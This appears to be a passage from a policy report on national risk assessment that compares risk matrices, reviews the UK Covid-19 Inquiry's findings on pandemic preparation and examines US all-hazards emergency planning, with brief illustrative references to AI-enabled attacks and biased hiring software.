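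A better argument is that precise figures for rare events may be spurious. Even *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which is critical of matrices, notes that people value them most when they have little or no data. The 3% estimate for pandemics rested on three events. If pandemics arrive at random and at a steady rate, three in a century is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6 to 8.8 a century, using a standard 95% interval. The chance over five years could be anywhere from 3% to 35%, which overlaps three of the UK's five likelihood bands. Writing "14%" may therefore suggest more knowledge than officials have, which supports the Royal Academy of Engineering's advice to rely less on likelihood.

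Uncertainty about likelihood is a good reason to publish a range, but it does not justify an open-ended impact band. Nobody knows how many people the next pandemic will kill, but officials are confident enough that it could kill hundreds of thousands to plan for it. They could add higher impact bands without claiming to know the likelihood more precisely.

The matrix is good enough for deciding which scenarios to examine more closely. Estimates that are a few times too high or too low do little damage there, because the closer examination should correct them. The Cabinet Office gives the matrix the fairly modest aim of comparing risks and informing contingency planning. The government's 2026 guide goes further and presents its consistent scales as a way for organisations to "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". The scales are too coarse for that, especially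 in the top band.

### Biased decisions and a rare AI catastrophe

Cox also concluded that a matrix's categories cannot provide a sound basis for allocating money. The categories leave out what a safeguard costs and how well it works. A comparison between two AI risks shows how much this can matter. Its figures are all invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose biased software used in hiring and lending wrongly turns down 200,000 people a year, costing each an average of £2,000. The harm is £400 million a year and is certain to continue unless someone acts. In a bad year the software turns down 300,000 people, and the harm is £600 million. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance each year that attackers use AI to help cause 100,000 deaths. At £2 million per death, the harm would be £200 billion.

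An organisation has £10 million to spend on one of these risks. It could spend the money on audits and corrections, which would cut the harm from biased decisions by 10%, or on safeguards against misuse, which would cut the chance of the attack by 30%.

| Measure (invented figures) | Biased decisions | AI-enabled attack | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | £400 million | £200 million | Biased decisions |
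| Worst case in one year | £600 million | £200 billion | Attack |
| Harm avoided in a year per pound spent | £4 | £6 | Attack |

Biased decisions rank first by expected loss, but the attack ranks first by worst case and by harm avoided. It ranks first by harm avoided for a separate reason, which is that the first safeguards against it happen to be very effective in this example.

A second £10 million spent on either risk might avoid less harm than the first. If it cut biased decisions by a further 8% of the original harm, it would avoid £3.20 of harm per pound. If it went to misuse safeguards and cut the chance of attack by a further 5% of its original level, it would avoid £1 per pound. An organisation with £20 million should then split it equally between the two risks. That would avoid £100 million of harm a year, compared with £72 million if it spent everything on bias and £70 million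 if it spent everything on the attack. Even an accurate ranking of the two risks would not show that splitting the money avoids the most harm.

The results depend heavily on the attack's assumed annual chance of 0.1%, which nobody could estimate with much confidence. At 0.01%, the first £10 million spent on the attack would avoid only 60p of harm per pound, and bias would come first by a wide margin. At 1%, it would avoid £60 per pound. The attack overtakes bias on harm avoided once its annual chance passes about one in 1,500, and on expected loss once it passes one in 500. A sensible planner would try to find out whether the chance is probably above or below those thresholds, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

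A UK-style matrix would help little here. UK officials would probably leave biased decisions off it because these are a continuing harm. If someone plotted them anyway, their likelihood would fall in the top band and their cost in the moderate one. The attack would score 5 for impact, and its likelihood over the two-year period used for malicious risks would be about 0.2%, on the border between the two lowest bands. A reader who added the scores would rank biased decisions first and could not see from the matrix that the attack might merit more of the next £10 million.

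Each of the three measures can also mislead people. A worst-case ranking ignores likelihood, so anyone who can describe a large enough disaster can put it at the top. Expected loss treats a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths as equivalent to 100 certain deaths, but many people would pay more to avoid the former because a society may struggle to recover from 100,000 deaths. If biased software keeps turning down the same people, a money value of £2,000 each may badly understate the harm to their lives, and the law may forbid the discrimination whatever it costs to fix.

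Harm avoided per pound is the most useful of the three for setting a budget, but calculating it requires evidence that the spending works. For hiring software, an organisation can count how many people are wrongly turned down before and after a correction. A fall in the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.07% a year is too small to observe, because even at the higher rate the organisation would expect to wait a thousand years for one attack. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether skilled testers can still get dangerous help from the system after the safeguards are in place.

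## Why a top-ranked pandemic risk did not produce adequate preparation in the UK

Despite their faults, the UK's risk assessments ranked pandemic flu highest from 2005 until the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials wrote a national strategy for a flu pandemic, practised their response and built stockpiles. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was among the world's best-prepared countries. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy almost at once and had to create mass testing, contact tracing and lockdown rules during the emergency.

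Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, investigated how this happened, using evidence from 68 witnesses and more than 18,000 documents. She found five major flaws in how the UK assessed risks such as pandemics:

- Officials relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic flu.
- They planned for the effects of a disease and gave little thought to stopping its spread.
- They did not properly consider how one emergency can set off others, including through the government's own response.
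- They overlooked long-term risks such as poor health, and the people whom those risks made vulnerable.
- They did not connect the assessment closely enough to strategy, so nobody worked out which skills, technology and facilities the country would need.

These flaws meant that the country prepared for the wrong emergency. Officials then left much of even that preparation unfinished.

### Two diseases and the gap between them

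The classified assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 each had two reasonable worst-case scenarios for new infectious diseases in people, one for a flu pandemic and one for an outbreak of some other new disease.

| Edition | Flu pandemic: deaths | Flu pandemic: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
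| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Casualties here are people who are harmed but do not die. In the 2019 edition, the flu scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the other scenario.

Covid-19 matched neither the flu scenario nor the one for a smaller outbreak. With more than 225,000 UK deaths, it was much closer in scale to the flu scenario, but officials had expected a coronavirus to cause the smaller kind of outbreak.

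The health department based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed infection in the UK. It did so even though an expert committee had advised it in 2013 that a new disease was likely to emerge, but that the committee could not yet say anything more about the likelihood or the impact. Planners who read the figure of 200 deaths could not tell how little evidence supported it.

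Officials did not include a coronavirus pandemic because they assumed that flu could represent every pandemic, an idea that some summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They can hardly have thought a coronavirus pandemic too unlikely. Their likelihood cutoff in 2014 and 2016 excluded only scenarios with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, and two dangerous coronaviruses had emerged since 2002.

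The idea was partly right, because any severe respiratory pandemic fills hospitals, keeps staff at home and uses up masks and gloves. But officials thought a new flu virus would spread too fast to contain. SARS had been different. In 2003 several countries controlled it by tracing and quarantining contacts, without a vaccine or a rapid test. The UK therefore linked containment with small outbreaks. In 2015 the health service began a programme for dangerous infections that had eight beds across England for patients with airborne diseases. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for disease control, regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale". Covid-19 required containment on the scale of a flu pandemic, which officials had no reason to prepare for under either scenario.

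Between 2008 and 2019, national risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the health department had developed a national contingency plan for SARS, but that plan may never have existed. When the inquiry asked for it, the government did not produce a UK-wide plan for SARS or for MERS, a related and deadlier disease. The inquiry received only an interim SARS plan from 2003, which one health agency had written for its own part of the response, and a 2014 MERS plan that Public Health England had marked as internal. Hallett was "not satisfied" that the national plans had ever existed. Officials may have written one and lost it, but a plan that nobody could find would not have helped in January 2020. This is an example of the false confidence that the Lords committee warned about, because readers of the assessments would have thought that the department had dealt with the risk.

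### Could officials have planned for more?

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the use of so few scenarios. She told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The UK's approach was to identify the capabilities it needed and adapt them quickly when something unexpected happened. She said that assessing several kinds of pandemic would have taken too many resources, and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

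Hammond was right that no government can plan for everything, and Hallett accepted this. But adding one more scenario, for a disease like SARS that spread as widely as flu, would presumably have taken only a modest amount of expert time. Laboratories, tracing teams and quarantine facilities would have cost far more, so limited capacity is a better excuse for not having them than for never asking whether the country might need them. Hammond's approach also depends on having capabilities close enough to those an emergency requires, and the UK had no mass testing system to adapt.

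Some witnesses went further and described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because the outbreaks of SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. In 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization had listed both diseases among its most urgent research priorities. In 2018 it added "Disease X", its name for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic.

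The importance of those warnings is easier to see now. Experts across the Western world considered flu the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Officials were justified in ranking flu first, but they were wrong to treat it as the only disease that could cause a pandemic.

### Planning for deaths instead of preventing them

The UK's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Its planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that, without effective treatment, up to 2.5% of those people would die. In a population of 67 million, that is up to 837,500 deaths. They wanted the country to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life as far as possible and rely on them to follow its advice voluntarily.

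People who called the UK well prepared in effect meant that it could manage deaths on this scale. According to the strategy, it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new flu virus, either abroad or on arrival in the UK. Planners came to treat the deaths in the worst case as inevitable, even though that scenario assumed no countermeasures and could have been a useful starting point for working out how many lives could be saved. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had worried in 2010 that people would mistake worst-case scenarios for predictions.

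Several people noticed the lack of attention to prevention. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials used the national assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but only "variably" to decide how to prevent them. He raised the problem twice more in 2014, with the Cabinet Office. In March 2017 the board that oversaw the next assessment said it was "admirable" to support decisions about prevention but did not want this to make the document less agile, and the 2019 assessment still paid too little attention to prevention.

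Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than planning for flu. He had a reason to blame a strategy he had inherited, although he had been in charge of it since July 2018. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, because a country also needs a plan in case containment fails.

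Officials had not seriously considered large restrictions on daily life, so they had not studied the harm these could do. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Government spending as a result of Covid-19 will exceed an estimated £376 billion. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for people staying at home for months.

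A senior Treasury official argued that the department did not have the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. Hallett wanted the Treasury only to work out its main options for pandemics of different kinds and severity. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote to Hammond in July 2019 that the national assessment did not capture well enough how risks amplify one another. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began about six months later.

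The UK also had a chance to learn from South Korea. In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 outbreak. The exercise produced 12 actions, including writing a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the briefing paper nor the comparison. By September 2016 it had paused a separate project on East Asian quarantine methods to make room for other work.

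South Korea, by contrast, had built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used them in January 2020. A recent and serious outbreak had prompted this work. The UK had only the exercise to learn from, and its health department did not act on all the lessons.

### Exercise Cygnus and its unfinished lessons

The UK's main rehearsal for a flu pandemic was Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from central government, the devolved nations, the health service, local partnerships and prisons. The exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic that was expected to affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Because it started so late, participants had no chance to practise stopping the virus early.

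Even for the disease the UK had planned for, the exercise report found that the country's plans, policies and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It contained 22 detailed lessons. One problem was that hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead could not expand enough.

At a meeting in February 2017, Prime Minister Theresa May and a committee of ministers agreed that officials should look at three ideas that later proved very relevant: asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and taking more radical measures to limit transmission. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that the country was not ready. The following month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, but the board's work plan omitted all three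 ideas.

The committee of ministers never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK. Hancock said that the board had reassured him when he became health secretary, because it seemed to have the work in hand. The supposed SARS plan might have reassured a reader of the national assessment in much the same way.

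Many of the people who would have to respond knew little about the results of pandemic exercises. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships of councils, emergency services and other local bodies that plan for emergencies, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not obtain the Cygnus report until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court, and did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local plans.

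### How pandemic flu disappeared from a Welsh register

Officials in Wales were too general, whereas planners in London had been too specific. The Welsh Government had no national risk register of its own and relied on the UK's assessment, but it kept a corporate risk register of anything that could stop it from carrying out its responsibilities.

In 2014 the Welsh Government's corporate risk register listed pandemic flu, with little detail, as one of five examples of the hazards and threats facing Wales. The 2019 edition did not mention pandemic flu and used the term "disruption event" to cover every type of civil emergency. The Welsh health department still had flu on its own register, but senior officials who relied on the corporate register would not have seen that a pandemic needed work from the whole government.

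A general entry can be useful for planning what most emergencies require, such as a control room and a rota of senior staff. It can't be used to check whether care homes have enough protective equipment, because the need for it depends on the emergency. Even so, the scores on the register indicated that the Welsh Government had become better able to limit the impact of a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, who became its most senior civil servant in 2021, accepted that the risks were "too generalised". He said they had probably given inappropriate assurance and should have been scored higher.

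### What the high ranking achieved

The high ranking did lead to some preparation. By January 2020 the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had drafted an emergency powers bill and completed some of its work on managing excess deaths. The government also had stockpiles of protective equipment. Chris Wormald, the health department's most senior official, said that national supplies never ran out, but that some places had shortages and staff there had to use the wrong equipment. Hancock described problems in getting supplies out of the stockpiles quickly. Buying the equipment was evidently easier than getting it to a particular hospital or care home in time.

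Preparations that were not specific to flu helped more. Masks and emergency powers are useful in many kinds of pandemic, but the UK had also stockpiled flu antivirals, which do not work against a coronavirus.

The UK would probably have been even less prepared without the high ranking, because ministers seem unlikely to have approved a three-day exercise for a risk they considered minor. But the ranking could not show whether they had bought the right things or ensure that anyone finished the work.

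### Did other risks crowd out pandemics?

Floods, storms and other routine emergencies may have taken the attention that pandemics needed. Hargreaves, the director of the government's crisis unit, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had made the Cabinet Office change its priorities. Hammond said a run of emergencies from 2016 had strained her fairly small response team and forced staff to set less urgent work aside.

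Brexit was the clearest case of other work crowding out pandemic preparation. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat paused all but a few essential activities to concentrate on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. Scotland's pandemic flu board did not meet for about seven months, partly because of no-deal planning. Northern Ireland stopped updating its guidance on how health and social care would cope with a surge of patients, and had not resumed the work when Covid-19 emerged.

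Like a pandemic, a no-deal Brexit was a serious disruption that might never happen, rather than a routine hazard. But it had a date, and ministers would be blamed immediately if they were not ready. They could always postpone pandemic planning for a few more months, whichever other risks were on the register.

Brexit planning also brought some benefits. The government recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could later move to pandemic work, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said this had made the UK "match fit" for Covid-19. That seems too generous, given how much pandemic work had stopped.

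The timing also shows that Brexit cannot explain most of the failure. Officials wrote the flu strategy in 2011 and had adopted the SARS-sized scenario by 2014. The flu board was behind schedule before the secretariat paused its other work. The board was supposed to finish everything by early 2018, but in April 2018 ministers were still setting out actions for the next 12 months. Hammond had warned in August 2017 that the health department had not committed enough resources.

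If the board had finished its work on time, the country would have been better prepared for flu. Hospitals and care homes would have had better plans for a surge of patients, which would have helped in 2020. But Cygnus had not tested mass contact tracing or lockdowns, and the board's plan did not include them. The focus on flu had left little attention for other possible pandemics.

Gaps in authority and responsibility also contributed. The health department was responsible for pandemics but could not order the Home Office to build health facilities at the border or make the Treasury plan support for businesses. Even within the department, nobody seems to have been responsible for some important questions. Emma Reed, the official in charge of pandemic preparedness from 2018, told the inquiry that no one had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Public Health England thought its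 job was to develop a test and pass it to laboratories, mainly in the health service, and never planned to carry out mass testing.

Budgets were the other main constraint. Sally Davies, Whitty's predecessor, said that the National Health Service had run at full capacity every winter for more than a decade. In November 2019 an internal email described the position of Northern Ireland's civil contingencies team as "dire" after years of underinvestment.

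Routine harms probably competed with pandemic preparation in the UK through the health budget rather than the risk register. A hospital that keeps a bed empty for a future pandemic cannot use it for someone who needs an operation now, and removing floods from the register would not have freed any beds.

Hallett left spending decisions to politicians, but thought that investing in testing and tracing beforehand would "plainly" have been worthwhile. A rough calculation supports that conclusion, although it is easier to reach after a pandemic. If a pandemic that costs the government £376 billion happens once a century, the average cost is nearly £3.8 billion a year. Preparation that reduced the cost by a quarter would save the government about £940 million a year on average, without counting any lives saved. Nobody knows whether testing and tracing would have saved that much, but the potential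 savings were large enough to justify investigating.

### How poor health made the pandemic worse

Chronic problems also made the catastrophe worse. The UK entered the pandemic with high levels of heart disease, diabetes, respiratory illness and obesity. Improvements in health had slowed, and the gap between the healthiest and least healthy groups had widened. Death rates from Covid-19 were significantly higher among disabled people and people with conditions such as dementia or diabetes. People in deprived areas and people from some ethnic minority groups were more likely to catch the virus and to die from it.

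Walport told the inquiry that the size of a risk depends on the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Diabetes makes someone more vulnerable once infected. Living in a crowded flat or having a job they cannot do from home can increase their exposure. A strained health service has less capacity to treat them. The virus would therefore probably have killed fewer people in a healthier and more equal country, although it is difficult to say how many fewer.

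Planners paid little attention to vulnerable groups. They thought about vulnerability mainly in terms of age and medical conditions, and the 2019 flu scenario had only a short section on vulnerable groups. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, two experts on health inequality, examined material from 12 exercises for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

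Reducing chronic risks therefore does not always compete with preparing for catastrophic ones. Money spent on preventing diabetes helps people every year and should also reduce deaths in the next pandemic. But improving a population's health takes decades, and it would not have given the UK the laboratories it needed in early 2020. The evidence supports working on both, and it strongly supports the government's new rule that the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks affect the acute ones.

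### What has changed since 2020

The UK began to rebuild its disease control system during the pandemic. In October 2021 it created the UK Health Security Agency, a permanent organisation for dealing with large health emergencies. The 2022 national assessment introduced more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) acknowledges that the earlier worst-case scenario was based on flu, and reports that the approach now covers all five routes of transmission.

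Those routes are respiratory, oral, blood and sexual, contact, and vector (spread by carriers such as mosquitoes). Planning by route should help officials prepare for unknown diseases without guessing which virus will cause them. In July 2025 the health department was finishing a respiratory plan that it intended to adapt for the other routes. The plan will need substantial changes, since masks and ventilation don't stop a disease that mosquitoes carry.

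The government accepted only part of Hallett's advice on who should lead preparation. She had recommended that the Cabinet Office take over for whole-system emergencies, such as severe pandemics, which involve all of government and society at once. The UK Government's (2025) response in January kept individual departments in charge but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. Six months later, it reported that the Cabinet Office now helped to lead work on each of these risks and had written plans for when it would take control. A ministerial committee on resilience, which was set up in July 2024 and includes the health secretary, should make disputes between departments easier to settle, but officials may still be unsure who must act when two departments share the lead.

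Departments must consider several scenarios when they assess a risk, but the government still uses a single reasonable worst-case scenario as its benchmark for building general capabilities. This could work if departments use the other scenarios to decide what to buy and practise. Otherwise, planners could again prepare too narrowly.

In March 2026 the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 flu strategy. It is supported by about £1 billion of investment in health protection, according to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. UKHSA will build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and the government will stockpile the chemicals and equipment that testing needs. Officials will also draft a bill for pandemics of any kind and prepare options for protecting communities, so that ministers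 do not have to devise them during an emergency. These commitments address what was missing in 2020, but many have not yet been met, and the target date for the improvements in England is 2030.

Officials drew on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, when they wrote the strategy. Thousands of people took part on three main days in September and October 2025. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, rather than flu or a coronavirus, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025). Participants also worked through the virus's emergence and attempts to contain it, which Cygnus had skipped by starting in the seventh week.

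In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the exercise's final phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and a full report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The report would therefore appear more than a year after the main exercise days. Hallett had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The government says the process can take up to 12 months. Until the report appears, councils and care providers cannot see all the lessons or check whether anyone is acting on them, which was also a problem after Cygnus.

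The government has started to let outsiders check its plans as well as its risk assessments. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office ran a pilot for independent panels that will examine how ready the country is for whole-system emergencies. If panel members can ask to see the plans that departments claim to have, they should be able to find out before an emergency if any are missing.

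## How US all-hazards planning treats rare disasters

British officials prepared for the wrong pandemic partly because they had planned around one disease. American all-hazards planners try to avoid this by preparing for the tasks that most emergencies share. This approach has worked fairly well for warning and coordination, but it has left gaps where a rare disaster needs something ordinary ones do not, such as a test for a new virus. Since 2025 the federal government has been moving away from all-hazards planning, mainly because disasters cost so much and it wants states to do more.

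### Shared tasks and annexes

FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) advises state and local planners to describe tasks common to several hazards once, in a base plan that also names who carries them out. For example, floods, wildfires and chemical spills may all force a town to evacuate people and open shelters.

Planners then add annexes to the base plan. A functional annex gives more detail on one task, and a hazard annex covers what is unusual about one danger. The guide lists 19 hazard annexes, including ones for pandemics, cyber incidents and volcanic ash. In a town near a river and a nuclear power station, the base plan might state who orders an evacuation and which schools become shelters. The flood annex would add the river level at which to give the order, and the radiological annex would explain how to check evacuees for contamination.

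A good base plan can help even in an emergency that nobody foresaw. The OECD calls all-hazards planning a preferred approach to many aspects of preparing for uncertainty. An official at the Department of Homeland Security told the OECD that some plans address a condition, such as a major power cut, without specifying a cause. If attackers used AI to shut down a power grid, hospitals would need generators and fuel just as they would after a storm.

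Annexes for new hazards are harder to arrange, because someone has to recognise the hazard and agree to take responsibility for it. The same official said leaders may avoid taking on a new risk without extra money, since they could be blamed if they failed. DHS has listed hostile uses of AI among the emerging risks it studies, but the OECD found no consistent process for assigning such risks to an owner.

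### How communities set their targets

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required FEMA to develop a national preparedness system. The system took its present form from Presidential Policy Directive 8, *National Preparedness* (White House, 2011), which names terrorism, cyber attacks, pandemics and catastrophic natural disasters among the greatest threats to the country. The directive told officials to define the capabilities the country needed and to measure progress towards them. The resulting National Preparedness Goal sorts its 32 core capabilities into five areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Three of the capabilities, including public warning and the coordination of operations, serve all five areas.

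The directive defines "prevention" as stopping acts of terrorism. A natural pandemic falls outside this definition, however many people it might kill, and so would an AI system that escaped its developer's control by accident. Officials can still work on such dangers under other headings, but an assessment of prevention under this system would not cover whether the country could stop an outbreak early. The definition makes sense for hurricanes, which nobody can prevent, but it suits infectious diseases less well, as the containment of SARS in 2003 showed.

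Communities set their own targets through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). States, territories and high-risk cities must complete one every three years, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The process has four main steps:

1. Officials choose threats and hazards that are reasonably likely to affect the community and would put the most strain on at least one capability.
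2. They estimate the effects, such as how many people would need shelter.
3. They set a target for each capability, usually with a number and a deadline.
4. In a separate annual review, they estimate what the community could do now and work out the gap.

In GAO's example, a community wants to shelter 20,000 residents within 48 hours and keep them for 14 days. It can shelter 17,000, leaving a gap of 3,000 people, including 1,000 with special needs. A budget committee can ask what 3,000 more places would cost, so this figure is much more useful to it than a score of 4 on a risk matrix.

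Likelihood matters only in the first step. Once officials have chosen a rare earthquake, the target reflects its full effects, however unlikely it is. But officials leave out any disaster they do not consider "reasonably likely", so the community may record no gap for an event that would overwhelm it.

Under the earlier version of the system, states and territories rated themselves from 1 to 5, with mixed results. In 2017 more than half of the ratings for public warning and for coordination were 4 or 5. Officials in Onslow County, North Carolina, credited their emergency operations centre with helping to coordinate the rescue of about 700 people after Hurricane Florence in 2018. For disaster housing, however, the share of ratings that were 1 or 2 fell only from 56% in 2013 to 51% in 2017. Some states lowered their housing scores after hurricanes revealed bigger gaps than they had reported.

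Although these gaps were known, little grant money went towards closing them. Of the $8.3 billion in FEMA preparedness grants from 2013 to 2018, about 87% went to the areas where communities already rated themselves highest. Recovery received about 1%, or $78 million, and only $2.4 million of that was for disaster housing. Some places needed their grants to keep staff, and one county official said that without the money the county would have no emergency management department. Others thought housing was a federal job. North Carolina officials thought it imprudent to buy and store temporary homes that the state might not need for years.

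That decision is reasonable for a single state, but most states could make the same decision about any expensive capability for a rare disaster. The capability would then exist only if the federal government provided it.

### Mass care in a hurricane and a pandemic

Mass care, one of the 32 capabilities, includes feeding and sheltering people and reuniting families. A hurricane and a severe respiratory pandemic both require it, but in very different forms.

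| Need | Hurricane | Severe respiratory pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Beds in a school or arena for people who have left home | Separate rooms for infected people who cannot isolate at home |
| Food | Meals at shelters and distribution points | Deliveries to people at home |
| Staff | Volunteers who can work close together | Fewer volunteers, since many are ill or at high risk |
| Duration | Usually days or weeks | Many months, perhaps in several waves |
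| Outside help | Neighbouring states | Little, because other states have the same needs |

Hurricane shelters save lives, but they can also spread disease during a pandemic. In 2020, US shelter guidance recommended about 110 square feet per person, up from about 40. If the community in GAO's example had planned its 17,000 places at 40 square feet each, the same buildings would hold about 6,200 people under the 2020 guidance, and the shortfall would grow from 3,000 places to about 13,800. Hurricanes can strike during a pandemic, and the National Academies' *Emergency Evacuation and Sheltering During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that Covid-19 made both evacuation and sheltering harder.

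A bigger difficulty is that states plan to rely on outside help. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, they lend each other staff and equipment, so no state has to keep enough for its own worst disaster. This works well when a storm hits two or three states. But by April 2020, the president had declared the COVID-19 pandemic a major disaster in all 50 states, the first time every state had been under such a declaration at once, and states bid against each other for masks and ventilators. A target that a state can meet only with its neighbours' help may therefore be almost useless in a pandemic, even if it is realistic for a hurricane.

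Mass care also doesn't include stopping the disease. A county that met every feeding and sheltering target could look after people in quarantine, but it would need tests and contact tracers to identify who should be there. Public health agencies handle testing and contact tracing, with their own budgets and specialists.

Many communities have weak mass care even for ordinary disasters. GAO found that the information some places gave FEMA about their mass care capability was not specific enough to help FEMA respond to the 2017 hurricanes. In *2023 National Preparedness Report*, a practitioner's review of FEMA's annual assessment, Riecker notes that communities called mass care a high priority but reported spending little grant money on it.

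### Counterterrorism money and Hurricane Katrina

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed what the all-hazards system paid for. In the four years before July 2005, DHS gave state and local governments $11.3 billion, primarily to prepare for terrorism, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005). The White House had written 15 scenarios to help officials decide which capabilities the country needed, and 12 of them were terrorist attacks. The other three were a flu pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane.

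GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities then on the DHS list, including search and rescue, applied to both terrorism and natural or accidental disasters. The main differences were in prevention, such as investigating and arresting terrorists. This is good evidence for the idea behind all-hazards planning, but the count gives cheap and expensive capabilities equal weight and does not measure how well any of them would work.

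It also means that counterterrorism money could have helped with floods and storms. Many recipients were still unhappy. GAO interviewed 69 emergency departments and state officials in ten states, and heard that the grants focused too heavily on terrorism and that local responders wanted equipment and training for the emergencies they faced more often. The interviews were not a representative sample, but the complaint soon gained attention. Katrina struck the Gulf Coast seven weeks after GAO's report, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the responders' comments might have predicted the poor federal response.

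The focus on terrorism can explain only part of that response. Officials had known for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans. In July 2004 they held an eight-day exercise on a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, but had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina arrived. A House of Representatives committee also pointed out in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that communities could use terrorism grants to buy equipment that was useful in other disasters.

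The White House review of the response to Hurricane Katrina blamed the system for waiting for states to ask for help. *Alone in the Storm*, Helmuth's legal critique of recent federal policy, quotes the review's finding that the system was "biased toward requests". A state normally had to exhaust its own resources first, which takes too long when people are stranded on rooftops. The federal plan included a Catastrophic Incident Annex that allowed Washington to send help without a governor's request, but officials never used it during Katrina.

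Helmuth concludes that the all-hazards design was sound and that officials failed to apply it. This is mostly persuasive, but the annex was also flawed because it depended on somebody deciding, in the confusion of the first hours, that this hurricane was beyond what the normal rules could handle. An automatic trigger, such as a forecast of a major storm hitting a city below sea level, would have reduced the risk of a missed or late decision.

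Rare and frightening attacks had drawn money away from more common disasters, which fits Hammond's account of British officials better than the Lords committee's fear that familiar risks would take priority. The imbalance persisted in 2019, when the two main terrorism grants together provided about $1 billion, more than three times the $315 million in the main all-hazards grant. FEMA officials told GAO that the required link to terrorism made it harder to close other gaps. More recently, FEMA has also set minimum shares of some grant money for border enforcement and election security.

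### Pandemic plans and the Covid-19 record

The United States planned for pandemics as well as terrorism. In November 2005 President George W. Bush published a National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. A plan with more than 300 actions followed in 2006. Federal guidance in 2007 advised communities to prepare to close schools and reduce contact between people in a severe pandemic. The UK's 2011 strategy largely assumed that the UK would not take these measures. Congress also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority in 2006, which later helped fund the Covid-19 vaccines.

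The country was much worse at keeping its supplies ready. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. The government never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million N95s and 30 million simpler surgical masks, together about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials estimated a severe pandemic could require.

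The stockpile was short of money partly because it had to prepare for several rare disasters at once. Hamby and Stolberg reported in a 2021 *New York Times* investigation that anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of its annual budget of about half a billion dollars for most of the previous decade. This is one of the clearest American examples of spending on one rare risk crowding out spending on another.

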